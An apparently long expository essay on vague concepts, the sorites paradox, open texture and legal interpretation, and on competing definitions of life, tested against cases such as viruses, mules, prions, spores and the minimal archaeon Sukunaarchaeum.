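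Degrees of truth can also conflict with ordinary logic. In many versions of the theory, "A and B" is only as true as the less true of its two parts. At stage 500, "the machine is a robot and it is not a robot" would then be half true, though most people would call it a plain contradiction.

Diana Raffman has a psychological explanation of why premise 2 is so convincing. Suppose we take someone through the stages in order and ask at each one whether the machine is a robot. At some point they have to switch from yes to no. Raffman suggests that when they switch at stage 430, say, they also become disposed to say no about stage 429 and several earlier stages, where they said yes moments before. They therefore never treat two neighbouring stages differently at the same time, and never notice crossing a border. Critics object that this explains how people behave when questioned, whereas the paradox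 concerns the stages themselves.

The theories differ over whether "robot" has an "if and only if" definition. Epistemicists hold that it could have an exact one that nobody can state, while supervaluationists hold that it has many permissible ones and that no fact favours any of them. If truth comes in degrees, an exact yes-or-no definition misdescribes the middle of the scale. But none of the theories would help a manufacturer decide whether to call the machine a robot at stage 450. Someone would have to choose a line, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* suggests judging such choices by their simplicity, their fruitfulness and how much settled usage they preserve.

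### Why a borderline category does not help

Adding a category of "borderline robots" for stages 301 to 599 does not avoid the problem. The cutoffs of 300 and 600 were only illustrations, and nobody could defend them against 299 and 601. The new category replaces one blurred border, between robots and everything else, with two, one between clear robots and borderline robots and another between borderline robots and clear non-robots. Each border creates its own sorites argument. At the first, the argument is that the machine is clearly a robot at stage 0, and steering one more movement surely cannot turn a clear robot into a borderline one, so the machine is clearly a robot at stage 1,000.

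Higher-order vagueness is vagueness about where a word's borderline cases begin and end. Twilight lies between day and night, but it is no easier to say when twilight begins than when day ends. Russell (1923), in *Vagueness*, made the same point about proposals to stop using words in their doubtful region, or "penumbra". We would not know where to stop, because the penumbra has no exact edge either. Adding categories makes the problem worse, because each new category along a scale adds another border.

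Supervaluationists face the problem again when they have to say which sharpenings are permissible, as do degree theorists when they have to say where complete truth ends. Epistemicists are better placed, because they can say that we also do not know where our knowledge ends.

Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think that higher-order vagueness is an illusion. Hardly anyone talks about borderline cases of borderline cases, which supports their view. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people also avoid repeating "know", as in "she knows that he knows that she knows", because it is confusing, though it makes sense. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, argues that the critics confuse two kinds of borderline borderline case, and that the supposed paradoxes disappear once we separate them. Whether the levels go on for ever matters little for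 classification. The twilight example is enough to show that someone who introduces a "semi-autonomous" class to avoid drawing one difficult line will have to draw two, one on each side of the new class.

### Open texture

The surgical machine is hard to classify only because of where it falls on a familiar scale. In "Verifiability" (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a different problem, which can affect a word even if nobody has ever had trouble applying it.

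Suppose you say there is a cat next door, then go in, see it, stroke it and hear it purr. Waismann asked what you should say if the creature later grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. The existing use of "cat" does not settle which, because cats have never done such things and nobody has needed a rule for them. J. L. Austin gave a similar example of a goldfinch that explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf.

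Waismann called this feature of words open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because their use already fluctuates, and a more exact rule can fix that. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that we could agree to call a man tall if and only if his height is at least 1.835 metres. But no rule can cover every possible surprise, because whoever writes it does not know what the surprises will be. Waismann described open texture as "something like possibility of vagueness". *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) explains that a word can be open to vagueness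 without being vague, in the same way that someone who could make a mistake has not necessarily made one.

The surgical machine illustrates the difference. Suppose a hospital decides that the machine is a robot if and only if the operator steers fewer than 500 of the 1,000 movements. This removes the vagueness from the scale, and the rule settles every case for years. Then the hospital buys a second computer program that does the surgeon's job and steers all 1,000 movements. The hospital can't apply the rule until someone decides whether a program can be an operator. Nobody had considered this because every operator had been human.

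Something like this has already happened to the word "mother", an example Shapiro and Roberts take from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Leaving aside adoption and stepmothers, the woman who produced the egg used to be the one who carried the child and gave birth to it, so people did not have to decide which of these made her the mother. Medical technology then made it possible for one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child. Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which of them is the "real" mother, because the word was not made for such a case. People can extend the word to the new case, use it differently in different contexts, or invent terms such as "gestational mother".

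Many philosophers make an exception for natural kinds such as gold, because scientists can discover whether an unforeseen substance belongs to the kind. Waismann disagreed. He imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it, but gave off a new kind of radiation.

His example is weaker if we define gold by its atomic number. A chemist who counted 79 protons would probably conclude that the substance was gold and that gold could do something unexpected. To leave the chemist unsure, Waismann would need a stranger case, perhaps one in which atoms with 79 protons had nothing else in common. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on whether natural kinds of this sort exist, but they note that physicists and chemists don't need a word to cover every possibility philosophers can imagine. They find open texture most plausible for artifacts, such as cars and chairs. Open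 texture is therefore a more obvious problem for a definition of "robot" than for one of "life", at least if life has an undiscovered nature.

### Vehicles in the park

Judges have to decide cases even when the meaning of a word doesn't settle them. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the British legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. A judge cannot settle a case in the penumbra by logic alone, because someone first has to decide whether the thing is a vehicle for the purpose of the rule.

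Hart warned against settling the matter with a definition taken from the standard case. A judge might notice that cars travel on land, propel themselves and can carry a person, and then treat these three features as necessary and sufficient for being a vehicle in every context. An electric toy car would then be a vehicle, while a bicycle and an aeroplane would not, whatever the consequences. Hart thought judges should decide such cases by considering the rule's social aims.

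Most of Hart's examples are familiar things at the edge of a word's use, so they are less extreme than Waismann's cat. But Hart also wrote that people keep inventing new variants, and in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he adopted the term "open texture" for legal language.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* that purpose matters even in the core. He asked what Hart would say if some local patriots wanted to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. Fuller thought the rule seems easy to apply to an ordinary car only because a noisy car defeats any purpose the rule is likely to have, whether that is to keep the park quiet or to protect people walking there.

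Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and freed the first would be disloyal to the law. The first man was asleep and the second was awake, so neither vagueness nor open texture explains the difficulty. The law is overinclusive because it covers a case outside its purpose, and underinclusive because it misses a case within it.

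Schauer (2008) points out in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller was objecting to the idea that language alone determines a core, not to the penumbra. The truck and the sleeping passenger show that a judge needs more than the meaning of a word to reach a sensible decision, but not that the word has no settled meaning apart from the rule's purpose. We have to know that the passenger was asleep before we can see that the station law gives a bad result. Purposes can also be as uncertain as words. A silent electric scooter would not disturb the quiet but could still injure someone, so asking about the rule's purpose would not help a judge who did not know whether the council meant to protect quiet or safety.

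Hart replied to those who would treat every case as open that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines". Fuller's examples still matter, because a rule could define "robot" exactly and yet apply to the wrong machines.

### What a blurred border shows

Two things can be different even if there is no sharp line between them. Nobody can name the minute at which day becomes night, but noon is in the day and midnight is in the night, and the difference matters to farmers. Someone who denies the difference because there is no sharp line is relying on something like premise 2 of the sorites argument, and the same reasoning would abolish the difference between a child and an adult. Similarly, if living things emerged from chemistry by small steps, there may have been no first living thing, but a bacterium is still alive and a pebble is not.

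Vague words are useful partly because they are vague. Russell pointed out that a vague belief is more likely to be true than a precise one. For example, the belief that a man is tall is more likely to be true than the belief that his height is between 6 feet 2 inches and 6 feet 3 inches. A witness who saw him for a moment can honestly report that he was tall, but not that his height was within that range.

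A vague word can still have necessary and sufficient conditions. "A skyscraper is a very tall building" may be a good definition even though "very tall" is vague, because "skyscraper" is vague in about the same cases. If vagueness were the only problem with defining "robot", a definition that was vague in the same cases might be enough.

Because the border is blurred, nobody can show by studying how people use "robot" alone that a machine stops being one at exactly 500 steered movements. A legislator may choose that number, but must defend it as a choice and accept that the law will treat two nearly identical machines differently. Borderline cases also make poor counterexamples. Usage does not settle whether the machine at stage 450 is a robot, so including it does not count against a definition. A definition that excludes the machine at stage 0, however, is wrong about the FDA's use of the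 word.

Cases that seem borderline sometimes turn out to have a clear answer, so we can be wrong to call them borderline too soon. A snake's tail, for example, begins where its rib cage ends. Detectives could not tell which of two identical twins had committed a crime until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. The philosopher Israel Scheffler concluded from such cases that we should never give up an inquiry on the ground that the question has no answer. That is probably too strict, since no further research will reveal how many grains make a heap. But a biologist who calls viruses a borderline case of life needs some reason to think that further research could not settle whether they are alive.

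## Definitions of life and their counterexamples

Viruses look like a borderline case of life partly because some definitions count them as alive and others don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the number of competing definitions at perhaps thousands. *What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman et al., 2025) collects definitions from 68 researchers, ranging from a few words to a paragraph. Most definitions build on a few ideas, namely that living things process energy, maintain themselves, evolve or carry information. Each idea explains something about organisms, but each also has problem cases.

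### Energy and metabolism

Organisms are highly ordered, although by the second law of thermodynamics entropy, a measure of disorder, never falls in an isolated system. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger explained in 1944 that organisms do not break this law, because they are not isolated. An organism can lower its own entropy if it raises the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much:

ΔS(organism) + ΔS(surroundings) ≥ 0

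This inequality explains why a growing calf must eat grass and give off heat. But a refrigerator that freezes water and warms the kitchen also satisfies the inequality, so satisfying it is not sufficient for life.

A narrower definition requires metabolism, the chemical reactions by which a thing takes in matter and energy to sustain itself. The usual counterexample is fire, which takes in fuel and oxygen, gives off waste, grows, spreads and goes out when the fuel is gone. Also requiring self-regulation does not clearly exclude fire, because a candle flame melts the wax that the wick draws up as fuel, and this keeps the flame at a fairly steady size.

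Dormant spores are a problem for definitions that require constant metabolism. When food runs out, some bacteria pack a copy of their DNA into a dry core inside several tough coats. The spore can go for years with little or no metabolism, then start growing again when nutrients return. Under such a definition, the bacterium would stop being alive when it became a spore and come back to life later.

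One can repair the definition by requiring only the capacity for metabolism. A spore has this capacity because it already contains the enzymes it needs to start up again. Biologists can test for it by adding nutrients, which revive a healthy spore but not one that heat has destroyed. But capacity alone is too broad a requirement, because a virus sets off a great deal of chemistry once it enters a cell, and dry wood has the capacity to burn. The definition therefore also has to require that a living thing have its own machinery for metabolism.

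### Self-maintenance

In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are autopoietic, or self-making. A system is autopoietic if its processes produce the parts that carry out those processes, including the boundary that holds the parts together. In a bacterium, for example, enzymes make the molecules of the cell membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. A candle flame is not autopoietic because it doesn't make the wax or the wick that it needs to burn.

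Autopoiesis explains how an organism can remain the same individual while it replaces most of its material. It also covers sterile animals, since it does not require offspring.

A mature human red blood cell has no nucleus or ribosomes (the structures that build proteins), so it cannot replace its worn-out proteins. It still burns glucose and circulates for about four months, and most biologists would call it a living cell. Conversely, chemists in the early 1990s made tiny droplets whose coating speeds up the reaction that produces more coating. The droplets make their own boundary and multiply, but hardly anyone thinks they are alive.

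A defender can reasonably reply that a red blood cell does not have to qualify by itself, because it is part of a living body and nobody expects a single definition to cover both organisms and their parts. The droplets are harder to exclude. Their need for ready-made ingredients from chemists is not enough to rule them out, since people also need vitamins that their bodies cannot make.

Obligate parasites, which can grow only in or on a host, depend on ready-made ingredients even more. The bacterium that causes epidemic typhus grows only inside other cells, takes many nutrients from them, and can import ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Biologists do not doubt that it is alive, so "self-making" must allow for a lot of outside help.

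### Gánti's criteria

The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti tried to work out the simplest chemical system that would behave like a living cell. His model, the chemoton, has three connected parts:

- A cycle of reactions takes in nutrients and makes more of its own chemicals, along with building blocks for the other two parts.
- A chain molecule acts as a template for copies of itself.
- A membrane encloses everything.

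Copying the template releases a by-product that the membrane needs to grow, so the membrane cannot outgrow the template. By the time the system has copied all its contents, the membrane has doubled in area. A sphere with twice the area would hold 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, times the original volume, but the contents have only doubled. Two spheres of the original size have twice the area and twice the volume, so dividing in two removes the mismatch.

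Gánti then separated what an individual needs to be alive from what a population needs to persist and evolve. A living individual must be a distinct unit, have a metabolism, stay stable as conditions change, contain a part that carries information, and regulate its own processes. Growth, reproduction, heritable change and death are only "potential" criteria, which some living individuals never meet. Sterile mules therefore count as alive. Viruses do not, because they have no metabolism, and neither does fire, because no part of it carries information about how to build a fire.

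The chemoton may also explain why the features of life occur together, and Boyd's account of natural kinds as homeostatic property clusters requires such an explanation. Each of the chemoton's three parts supplies something the others need. But an organism can lose one of these parts and survive if a host supplies what that part provided. Dormant spores are also a problem, unless "have a metabolism" means having the capacity to metabolize.

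### The NASA working definition

The best-known definition based on evolution describes life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Walker, in *Life doesn't have to be biological*, traces it to a working group that John Rummel organised while he managed NASA's programme for research on life beyond Earth. The definition is not an official NASA position, and people have disputed almost every word of it.

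Read literally, "self-sustaining" would exclude every animal, since animals have to eat. The chemist Steven Benner explains in his *Q&A* that the panel meant only that a living thing must not need an intelligent keeper to provide for it. This meaning excludes self-copying molecules in a test tube that a chemist has to keep supplying with ingredients, but it includes parasites, because an infected animal is not their keeper.

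However, the domestic silk moth can barely fly, and its caterpillars rely on people to bring them mulberry leaves, so it is hard to see how silk moths are alive on Benner's reading. A caterpillar's body runs itself once somebody has fed it, but so does the test tube, so this does not distinguish them. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* interprets the word as implying continuous metabolic activity, which includes the silk moth but excludes the dormant spore.

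In *On the definition of a self-sustaining chemical reaction system*, Liu used example systems to try to define "self-sustaining" exactly. The biologist Wentao Ma, who reviewed the paper, found the analysis convincing but asked for more about how those systems relate to real organisms. An exact meaning would help define life only if it also fitted the organisms the definition is supposed to cover.

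The word "chemical" excludes computer programs, even ones that evolve. In the early 1990s, the biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a virtual computer in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The system randomly changed the programs and deleted old ones as memory filled up. Ray's original program had 80 instructions. Soon there were programs with only 45, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Other programs evolved resistance to these parasites, and an arms race followed.

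Critics of digital life object that a simulation is not the thing it represents, just as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. This is a good objection to a simulated metabolism, but it is weaker against Tierra's copying, because the programs really do copy themselves in a computer's memory.

Benner defends the word "chemical" in the panel's definition as a belief about what exists. He accepts that people can imagine living beings made of pure energy, and writes that if we met some and they talked to us, we would "instantly revise our definition". He does not allow for them now because he thinks they are impossible. The definition is therefore closer to a scientific hypothesis than to a list of conditions that must hold for every imaginable case. But Tierra's programs exist, and anyone who excludes them needs a reason why chemistry matters, beyond the fact that all known organisms are chemical.

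The mule is the standard counterexample to the definition of life as a system capable of Darwinian evolution. Horses have 64 chromosomes and donkeys have 62, so a mule inherits 63, which do not pair up properly when eggs or sperm form. Mules are almost always sterile, and a sterile animal seems incapable of Darwinian evolution.

But if this objection worked, it would also exclude fertile horses. Ma, in *The essence of life* (2016), notes that no individual undergoes Darwinian evolution. A horse grows and ages, while gene frequencies change in the population over generations. Ma concludes that the definition conflates how individuals sustain themselves with how lineages evolve. Chodasewicz (2013), in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, defends the Darwinian definition against the "mule's problem" and discusses life as a collective phenomenon.

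One way to write the repaired definition is in two parts:

1. A lineage is a form of life if and only if it is capable of Darwinian evolution.
2. An individual is alive if and only if it sustains itself and belongs to, or descends from, such a lineage.

The words "descends from" are necessary because mules do not form a lineage of their own. The definition now includes mules, worker ants and the last member of a dying species. It excludes a dead mule and a shed hair, which come from an evolving lineage but do not sustain themselves.

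This repair works because biologists already had a separate reason to apply evolution to populations. But if life requires ancestors, a cell that chemists built from scratch could not be alive, even if it were identical to a bacterium. A defender can mostly avoid this problem by also counting as alive any individual that could found an evolving lineage, which excludes only sterile cells built from scratch.

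The words "capable of" mean that the definition requires only the capacity to evolve, so a dormant spore counts. This wording also makes the definition hard to use in the search for life on other planets, its original purpose. Scientists testing Martian soil with a lander cannot wait thousands of generations to see whether anything in it evolves. They would have to look for signs of the capacity to evolve, such as molecules that could store and copy genetic information.

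**Darwinian evolution.** Evolution by natural selection requires individuals that vary, pass on their differences and reproduce more or less successfully because of them. Fire spreads but has no inheritance. A forest fire burns the same way whether a match or lightning started it, because its heat and speed depend on fuel and weather.

Crystals come closer to qualifying. A growing crystal repeats its pattern layer by layer, along with some of its defects, and pieces that break off can start new crystals. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that clay crystals that copied their defects were the first things on Earth to evolve. Ordinary salt crystals do not qualify, since their defects make little difference to how many new crystals they start. If Cairns-Smith's clays did evolve, the NASA definition might include them.

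Prions are a more serious problem because they are known to evolve. A prion, such as the one that causes mad cow disease, is a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold too. Prions contain no DNA or RNA, but the protein can misfold into several shapes, and each prion passes on its own shape. When biologists treated prion-infected cells with a drug that suppressed prions, resistant variants spread. Under Benner's reading of "self-sustaining", prions seem to meet every condition of the definition, although few biologists consider them alive.

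The biologist Will Ratcliff, whom Bender and colleagues surveyed, requires "open-ended" Darwinian evolution for life. That would probably exclude prions, because the host's gene determines the protein's sequence and only its shape can vary. Bacteria, by contrast, can add new genes and change old ones without obvious limit. Nobody can say exactly how much variation is enough, but prions have much less than any borderline case would.

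### Information

The physicist Chris Adami gave Bender and colleagues a definition that does not mention chemistry: "Life is information that can replicate itself." In his more exact version, life is a property of a group of units that share information. The group must keep its entropy well below the maximum for far longer than the material carrying the information would normally last.

Consider a population of DNA strands, each 100 letters long. DNA has four letters, so each position can carry two bits of information. If every possible sequence is equally common, the population has its maximum entropy of 200 bits. If all the strands have the same sequence, the entropy is zero, and the information they share is the difference:

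information = maximum entropy − actual entropy = 200 − 0 = 200 bits

Copying errors raise the entropy and would eventually destroy the information, but selection removes harmful errors and keeps the entropy low. Some genes have therefore survived for billions of years, although a DNA molecule left alone breaks down much sooner. Adami's definition also excludes diamonds because it requires the information to outlast the material that carries it, and a diamond's pattern lasts only because the material is durable.

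Adami's definition includes viruses and Tierra's programs, but it may also include payroll files. Suppose a company keeps the same file in the working memory of 100 servers for ten years. The electric charges that store the file would leak away within seconds if the servers did not keep renewing them, and the servers correct any copy that differs from the rest. The set of copies therefore keeps its entropy low for hundreds of millions of seconds. Adami could reply that the file does not replicate itself, because other software copies it, but he would then have to explain why a virus counts when it also relies on other machinery to copy it.

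### Viruses, parasites and Sukunaarchaeum

A virus relies on its host cell's ribosomes to make its proteins, and outside a cell it is an inert particle of genetic material in a protein coat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some biologists think virus particles are alive, others think they are not, and a third group thinks a virus is alive only inside an infected cell and is otherwise like a seed. The comparison is imperfect because a seed contains its own ribosomes and enzymes.

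Giant viruses have weakened the contrast biologists once tended to draw between cells and viruses, which they regarded as very small and simple. Mimivirus, which infects amoebae, is so large that its discoverers first took it for a bacterium. Its genome has about 1.2 million base pairs (the paired letters of DNA), more than many parasitic bacteria have, and about a thousand genes, including some for parts of the machinery that makes proteins. But it has no ribosomes, so it still depends on a cell to make its proteins.

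In 2025, Japanese biologists reported an organism that differs from a bacterium in almost the opposite way. They had isolated a single-celled alga from Pacific seawater and sequenced all the DNA associated with it. Some of that DNA came from an unknown archaeon, a member of one of the two main groups of cells without nuclei. They named the archaeon *Candidatus* Sukunaarchaeum mirabile. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025), its genome has 238,000 base pairs, which makes it less than half the size of the smallest archaeal genome previously known and about a fifth the size of Mimivirus's. The team first suspected that it was a fragment of a larger genome, but different sequencing methods and computer programs all produced the same complete circle of DNA.

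The 2025 preprint *Candidatus Sukunaarchaeum mirabile is a novel archaeon with an unprecedentedly small genome* reports that the archaeon's genome lacks virtually all recognisable metabolic pathways. More than half of the genome is for copying DNA and making proteins. The organism apparently cannot make nutrients or obtain energy by itself, so it must depend on a host. The University of Tsukuba's October 2026 announcement, *栄養もエネルギーも自分でつくらない微生物「スクナ古細菌」を発見*, likewise describes a microbe that has lost almost all its genes for making nutrients and energy.

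Takuro Nakayama, who led the research on Sukunaarchaeum, told Quanta Magazine that there is a "fundamental gap" between the microbe and viruses, because it has ribosomes and they do not. A photograph caption in *Microbe Discovered With One of The Smallest Genomes on Record* (Cockerill, 2026) describes it as an organism that "acts more like a virus than a cell", which is misleading, at least about how it makes proteins.

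The organism's apparent lack of metabolism is also uncertain. In late 2025, biologists knew the organism only from its DNA and had not seen it or identified its host cell. Many of its genes match nothing in the databases, and the microbial ecologist Puri López-García sees a slim possibility that some are metabolic genes that have changed beyond recognition. The word "metabolism" is also ambiguous. Joining amino acids into a protein is a chemical process that uses energy, so in a broad sense any cell with working ribosomes has some metabolism.

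The bacterium *Carsonella ruddii*, which lives inside sap-feeding insects, has an even smaller genome of about 159,000 base pairs. It has kept genes for making nutrients that its host needs but has lost much of its ability to reproduce on its own. A definition that requires a cell to handle its own metabolism and reproduction would therefore exclude both organisms, for opposite reasons.

One could instead count only things with ribosomes as alive, which would include Sukunaarchaeum and *Carsonella* and exclude viruses. This would suit many biologists, and it is a clear and easy working test for organisms on Earth. It is much less convincing as a theoretical definition. Ribosomes are complicated and presumably evolved from something simpler, so the first organisms may not have had them, and organisms on other planets may make their parts in another way.

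### The cases compared

The table applies each definition in its original form. "NASA" uses Benner's reading of "self-sustaining" and counts an individual as capable of evolution if it can leave offspring that vary. "Gánti" refers to his five criteria for individuals.

| Case | Usual judgement | Metabolism | Autopoiesis | Gánti | NASA | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus, including giant viruses | Disputed | Not alive | Not alive | Not alive | Alive | Alive |
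| Mule | Alive | Alive | Alive | Alive | Not alive | Unclear |
| Prion | Usually not alive | Not alive | Not alive | Not alive | Alive | Unclear |
| Dormant spore | Alive | Not alive | Not alive | Not alive | Alive | Alive |
| Fire | Not alive | Alive | Not alive | Not alive | Not alive | Not alive |
| Salt crystal | Not alive | Not alive | Not alive | Not alive | Not alive | Unclear |
| Typhus bacterium | Alive | Alive | Unclear | Alive | Alive | Alive |
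| Sukunaarchaeum | Usually alive | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Alive | Alive |
| Tierra program | Disputed | Not alive | Not alive | Not alive | Not alive | Alive |

It is unclear whether a mule is alive under the information definition, because its cells copy their DNA but the animal has no offspring. The definition gives no outright wrong answers in the table, but it would have wrongly counted the payroll files as alive if they had been included.

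Two of the repairs fix the intended mistakes without causing obvious new ones. The first three definitions count the spore as alive if a capacity for metabolism is enough, as long as the machinery belongs to the organism. NASA's definition counts the mule as alive if the evolution requirement applies to lineages. With the first repair, Gánti's criteria agree with the usual judgement wherever that judgement is firm. They still leave Sukunaarchaeum unclear. Viruses and Tierra programs are poor counterexamples because people disagree about whether they are alive.

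Gánti's success is less impressive than it looks, because he designed the chemoton to resemble a cell, and all the uncontroversial organisms in the table are cells or are made of cells. His criteria might do much worse with organisms that had a different chemical organisation.

Other repairs handle some cases but have trouble with others. Defining "self-sustaining" as "without a keeper" allows for organisms' need for food but excludes silk moths, which depend on keepers. Requiring information to replicate "itself" excludes the payroll file but makes it doubtful whether a virus qualifies. Requiring an organism to have its own metabolic machinery works for spores but not for Sukunaarchaeum, which has its own machinery for making proteins but apparently not for making their ingredients. All three repairs have trouble because every organism depends on its surroundings to some extent. A definition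 would have to specify which kinds of help a living thing can receive, and biologists have not agreed on an answer.

### A survey of 68 definitions

Bender and colleagues studied this disagreement by asking researchers in biology, physics, computer science and other fields to define life, preferably in no more than three sentences. They chose people who had published relevant work and told them to think as broadly as they liked, including about life beyond Earth. They then sorted the 68 definitions by hand into overlapping themes.

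No theme appeared in more than about a third of the answers. The most common was dynamics, which includes self-organisation. The preprint reports its share as 29%, but lists 21 of the 68 respondents under it, which is 31%. Energy and thermodynamics appeared in 26% of the definitions and information in 25%. Only 14 respondents, about a fifth, are listed under replication, reproduction, evolution and heredity, despite the popularity of the NASA definition. Seven are listed as opposing a strong definition.

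The team also used three language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to compare every pair of definitions. Each model scored each pair three times in each order, on a scale from −1 for incompatible to 1 for closely aligned, and the pair's final score was the average of all 18 scores. The researchers then grouped similar definitions and found eight clusters. The two largest, labelled "Cognitive Autonomy" and "Dissipative Self-Organizing Systems", contained 24 and 21 definitions, together 66% of the total.

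The eight clusters are not very stable. The three models produced 7, 11 and 11 clusters when used separately. Bender and colleagues report an overall stability of 53.7%, meaning that all three models agreed on whether to group or separate a pair in just over half of cases.

Even unrelated groupings would agree about many pairs, because most pairs belong to different clusters. Given the sizes of the eight clusters, two definitions picked at random have a 23.3% chance of being in the same one. Three unrelated groupings with clusters of those sizes would therefore agree about 0.233³ + 0.767³, or roughly 46%, of the pairs. This is a rough comparison because the models' own clusters had different sizes, but it suggests that the models' 53.7% agreement is not much better than chance. The similarity scores are more reliable, with correlations between the models of 0.73 to 0.81, so the models largely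 agreed about which definitions were alike even though they agreed much less about where to divide them into groups.

*Biological Theory* published the study in 2026. The supplement to that version (Bender, Kofman and colleagues 2026, in *What Lives?*) lists 25 definitions in Claude's largest cluster, as the preprint does. But Claude's accompanying analysis counts themes out of 23, so those counts cannot be complete. Readers can check the groupings against the original answers in the full email exchange, published in *What is Life?* (2026), a special issue of another journal.

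The sample is a further limitation. Bender and colleagues picked the respondents by hand and do not claim that the group represents any field. Forty-one of the 68 worked in the United States. Two, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Michael Levin, also co-wrote the study, although neither saw the other definitions before writing his own. The percentages therefore describe these 68 answers rather than the opinions of scientists in general.

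Just over half of the definitions (54%) treated life as continuous, meaning that things can be more or less alive, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that researchers often see the difference between life and non-life as one of kind rather than degree. A narrow majority in a hand-picked group is not enough to show that opinion has changed.

Bender and colleagues also conclude from their map of definitions that life is a continuous landscape rather than a set of separate categories. But the map shows only that the definitions form a continuum, which could be true even if life had a sharp boundary. Before chemists knew about atomic numbers, a map of definitions of gold might have looked just as continuous, even though an atom is gold only if it has exactly 79 protons.

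## The dispute over whether life should be defined

Chemists found out what gold is by developing a theory of matter, which led them to atomic number, rather than by comparing definitions of gold. In 2002 the philosopher Carol Cleland and the planetary scientist Christopher Chyba argued that biologists should likewise give up the search for a definition of life and work towards a general theory of it. *What are definitions of life good for?* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2017) quotes Cleland and Chyba's verdict that defining life is "fundamentally misguided".

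### Cleland and Chyba's argument

Their argument, which Cleland has developed in later work, has roughly this form:

1. A definition analyses a concept. It states, as necessary and sufficient conditions, what people already mean by a word.
2. Life is a natural kind, so its nature does not depend on what people mean by "life".
3. Scientists discover the nature of a natural kind by developing and testing a theory, and analysing the concept cannot replace this work.
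4. Biologists have no general theory of life, and they know only one example of it.
5. Therefore, a definition written now would only record current beliefs about life on Earth, and it might blind scientists to other forms of life.

Biologists have described more than a million species, but they know only one example of life, because all known organisms descend from a single population of cells, the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), and inherited its basic chemistry. A biologist who finds ribosomes in both a mushroom and a whale learns little about whether life in general needs them, since both species inherited them from LUCA. Astrobiologists call this the N = 1 problem.

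Cleland's main illustration is water, which Alvarado (2023) explains in detail in *¿Es la vida una clase natural?* ("Is life a natural kind?"). Before molecular chemistry, people recognised water as a clear, tasteless, odourless liquid that dissolves many things. Alchemists gave most weight to its power as a solvent, so they called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or "strong water". These standards also left it unclear whether ice and steam were water. A seventeenth-century chemist could have thought about the word for years without discovering that salt water and distilled water both consist mainly of H₂O, and that nitric acid is a different substance. Cleland thinks biologists are now in a similar position with life.

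The comparison draws on a theory of reference that the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. On this theory, people give a natural kind its name by pointing to samples, and the name then applies to whatever has the same nature as the samples. Alvarado expresses the idea with possible worlds, which are ways that everything could have been. Applied to water, his formula is:

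x is water in world w if and only if x in w is the same kind of thing as *this* in the actual world.

Here "this" refers to a sample. The rival view is that a list of conditions fixes the meaning:

x is water in world w if and only if x in w meets conditions C₁, C₂, … and Cₙ.

The two views differ over what happens when scientists change their minds. Aristotle thought that water was one of the basic elements. If being an element had been part of the meaning of "water", the chemists who showed in the 1780s that water is a compound would have discovered that there is no water. On Kripke and Putnam's view, they discovered that Aristotle was wrong about water. Alvarado argues that "life" works the same way. Nobody hesitates to translate the Greek *bios* as "life", although Homer's beliefs about biology were very different from ours.

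The theory is doubtful as an account of how people ordinarily talk, since experiments have found that many people do not classify water by its chemistry alone. But Cleland's argument requires only the weaker claim that life may have a nature we have not discovered, and that thinking about the word will not reveal it.

### Whether the argument rules out definitions

The first premise is too narrow, because the definition of gold by its atomic number did not come from analysing a concept. Alvarado calls theoretical definitions of this kind "real definitions", a term from the Aristotelian tradition. He accepts that life is a natural kind and that only empirical research can reveal its nature, but argues that a successful theory of life might allow biologists to write a real definition. He thinks biologists should be cautious about any proposed definition because they have only one example of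 life, but that they can still look for one.

Cleland would probably not call the result a definition. She is reluctant even to define water as H₂O, because the formula alone does not explain properties such as water's specific heat. Here the two philosophers disagree mostly about the word "definition". Both want the theory to come first. Alvarado accepts that a theory may never produce a definition, since it might state laws that all living things obey without identifying anything unique to living things.

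Knuuttila and Loettgers object that Cleland puts researchers in a double bind. She tells them to look for a theory of life instead of a definition, but also says that one example of life is too few to support a theory. She proposes looking for more examples. In 2005 she and the biochemist Shelley Copley suggested that Earth might have a "shadow biosphere" of microbes with a different biochemistry. Assumptions about life could hide such microbes, because biologists often survey microbes by searching for genes that all known cells share, which would miss any microbe without those genes. Nobody has found one. Chemists might also make a second example in the laboratory, but it would not be independent of the first if they modelled it on known cells.

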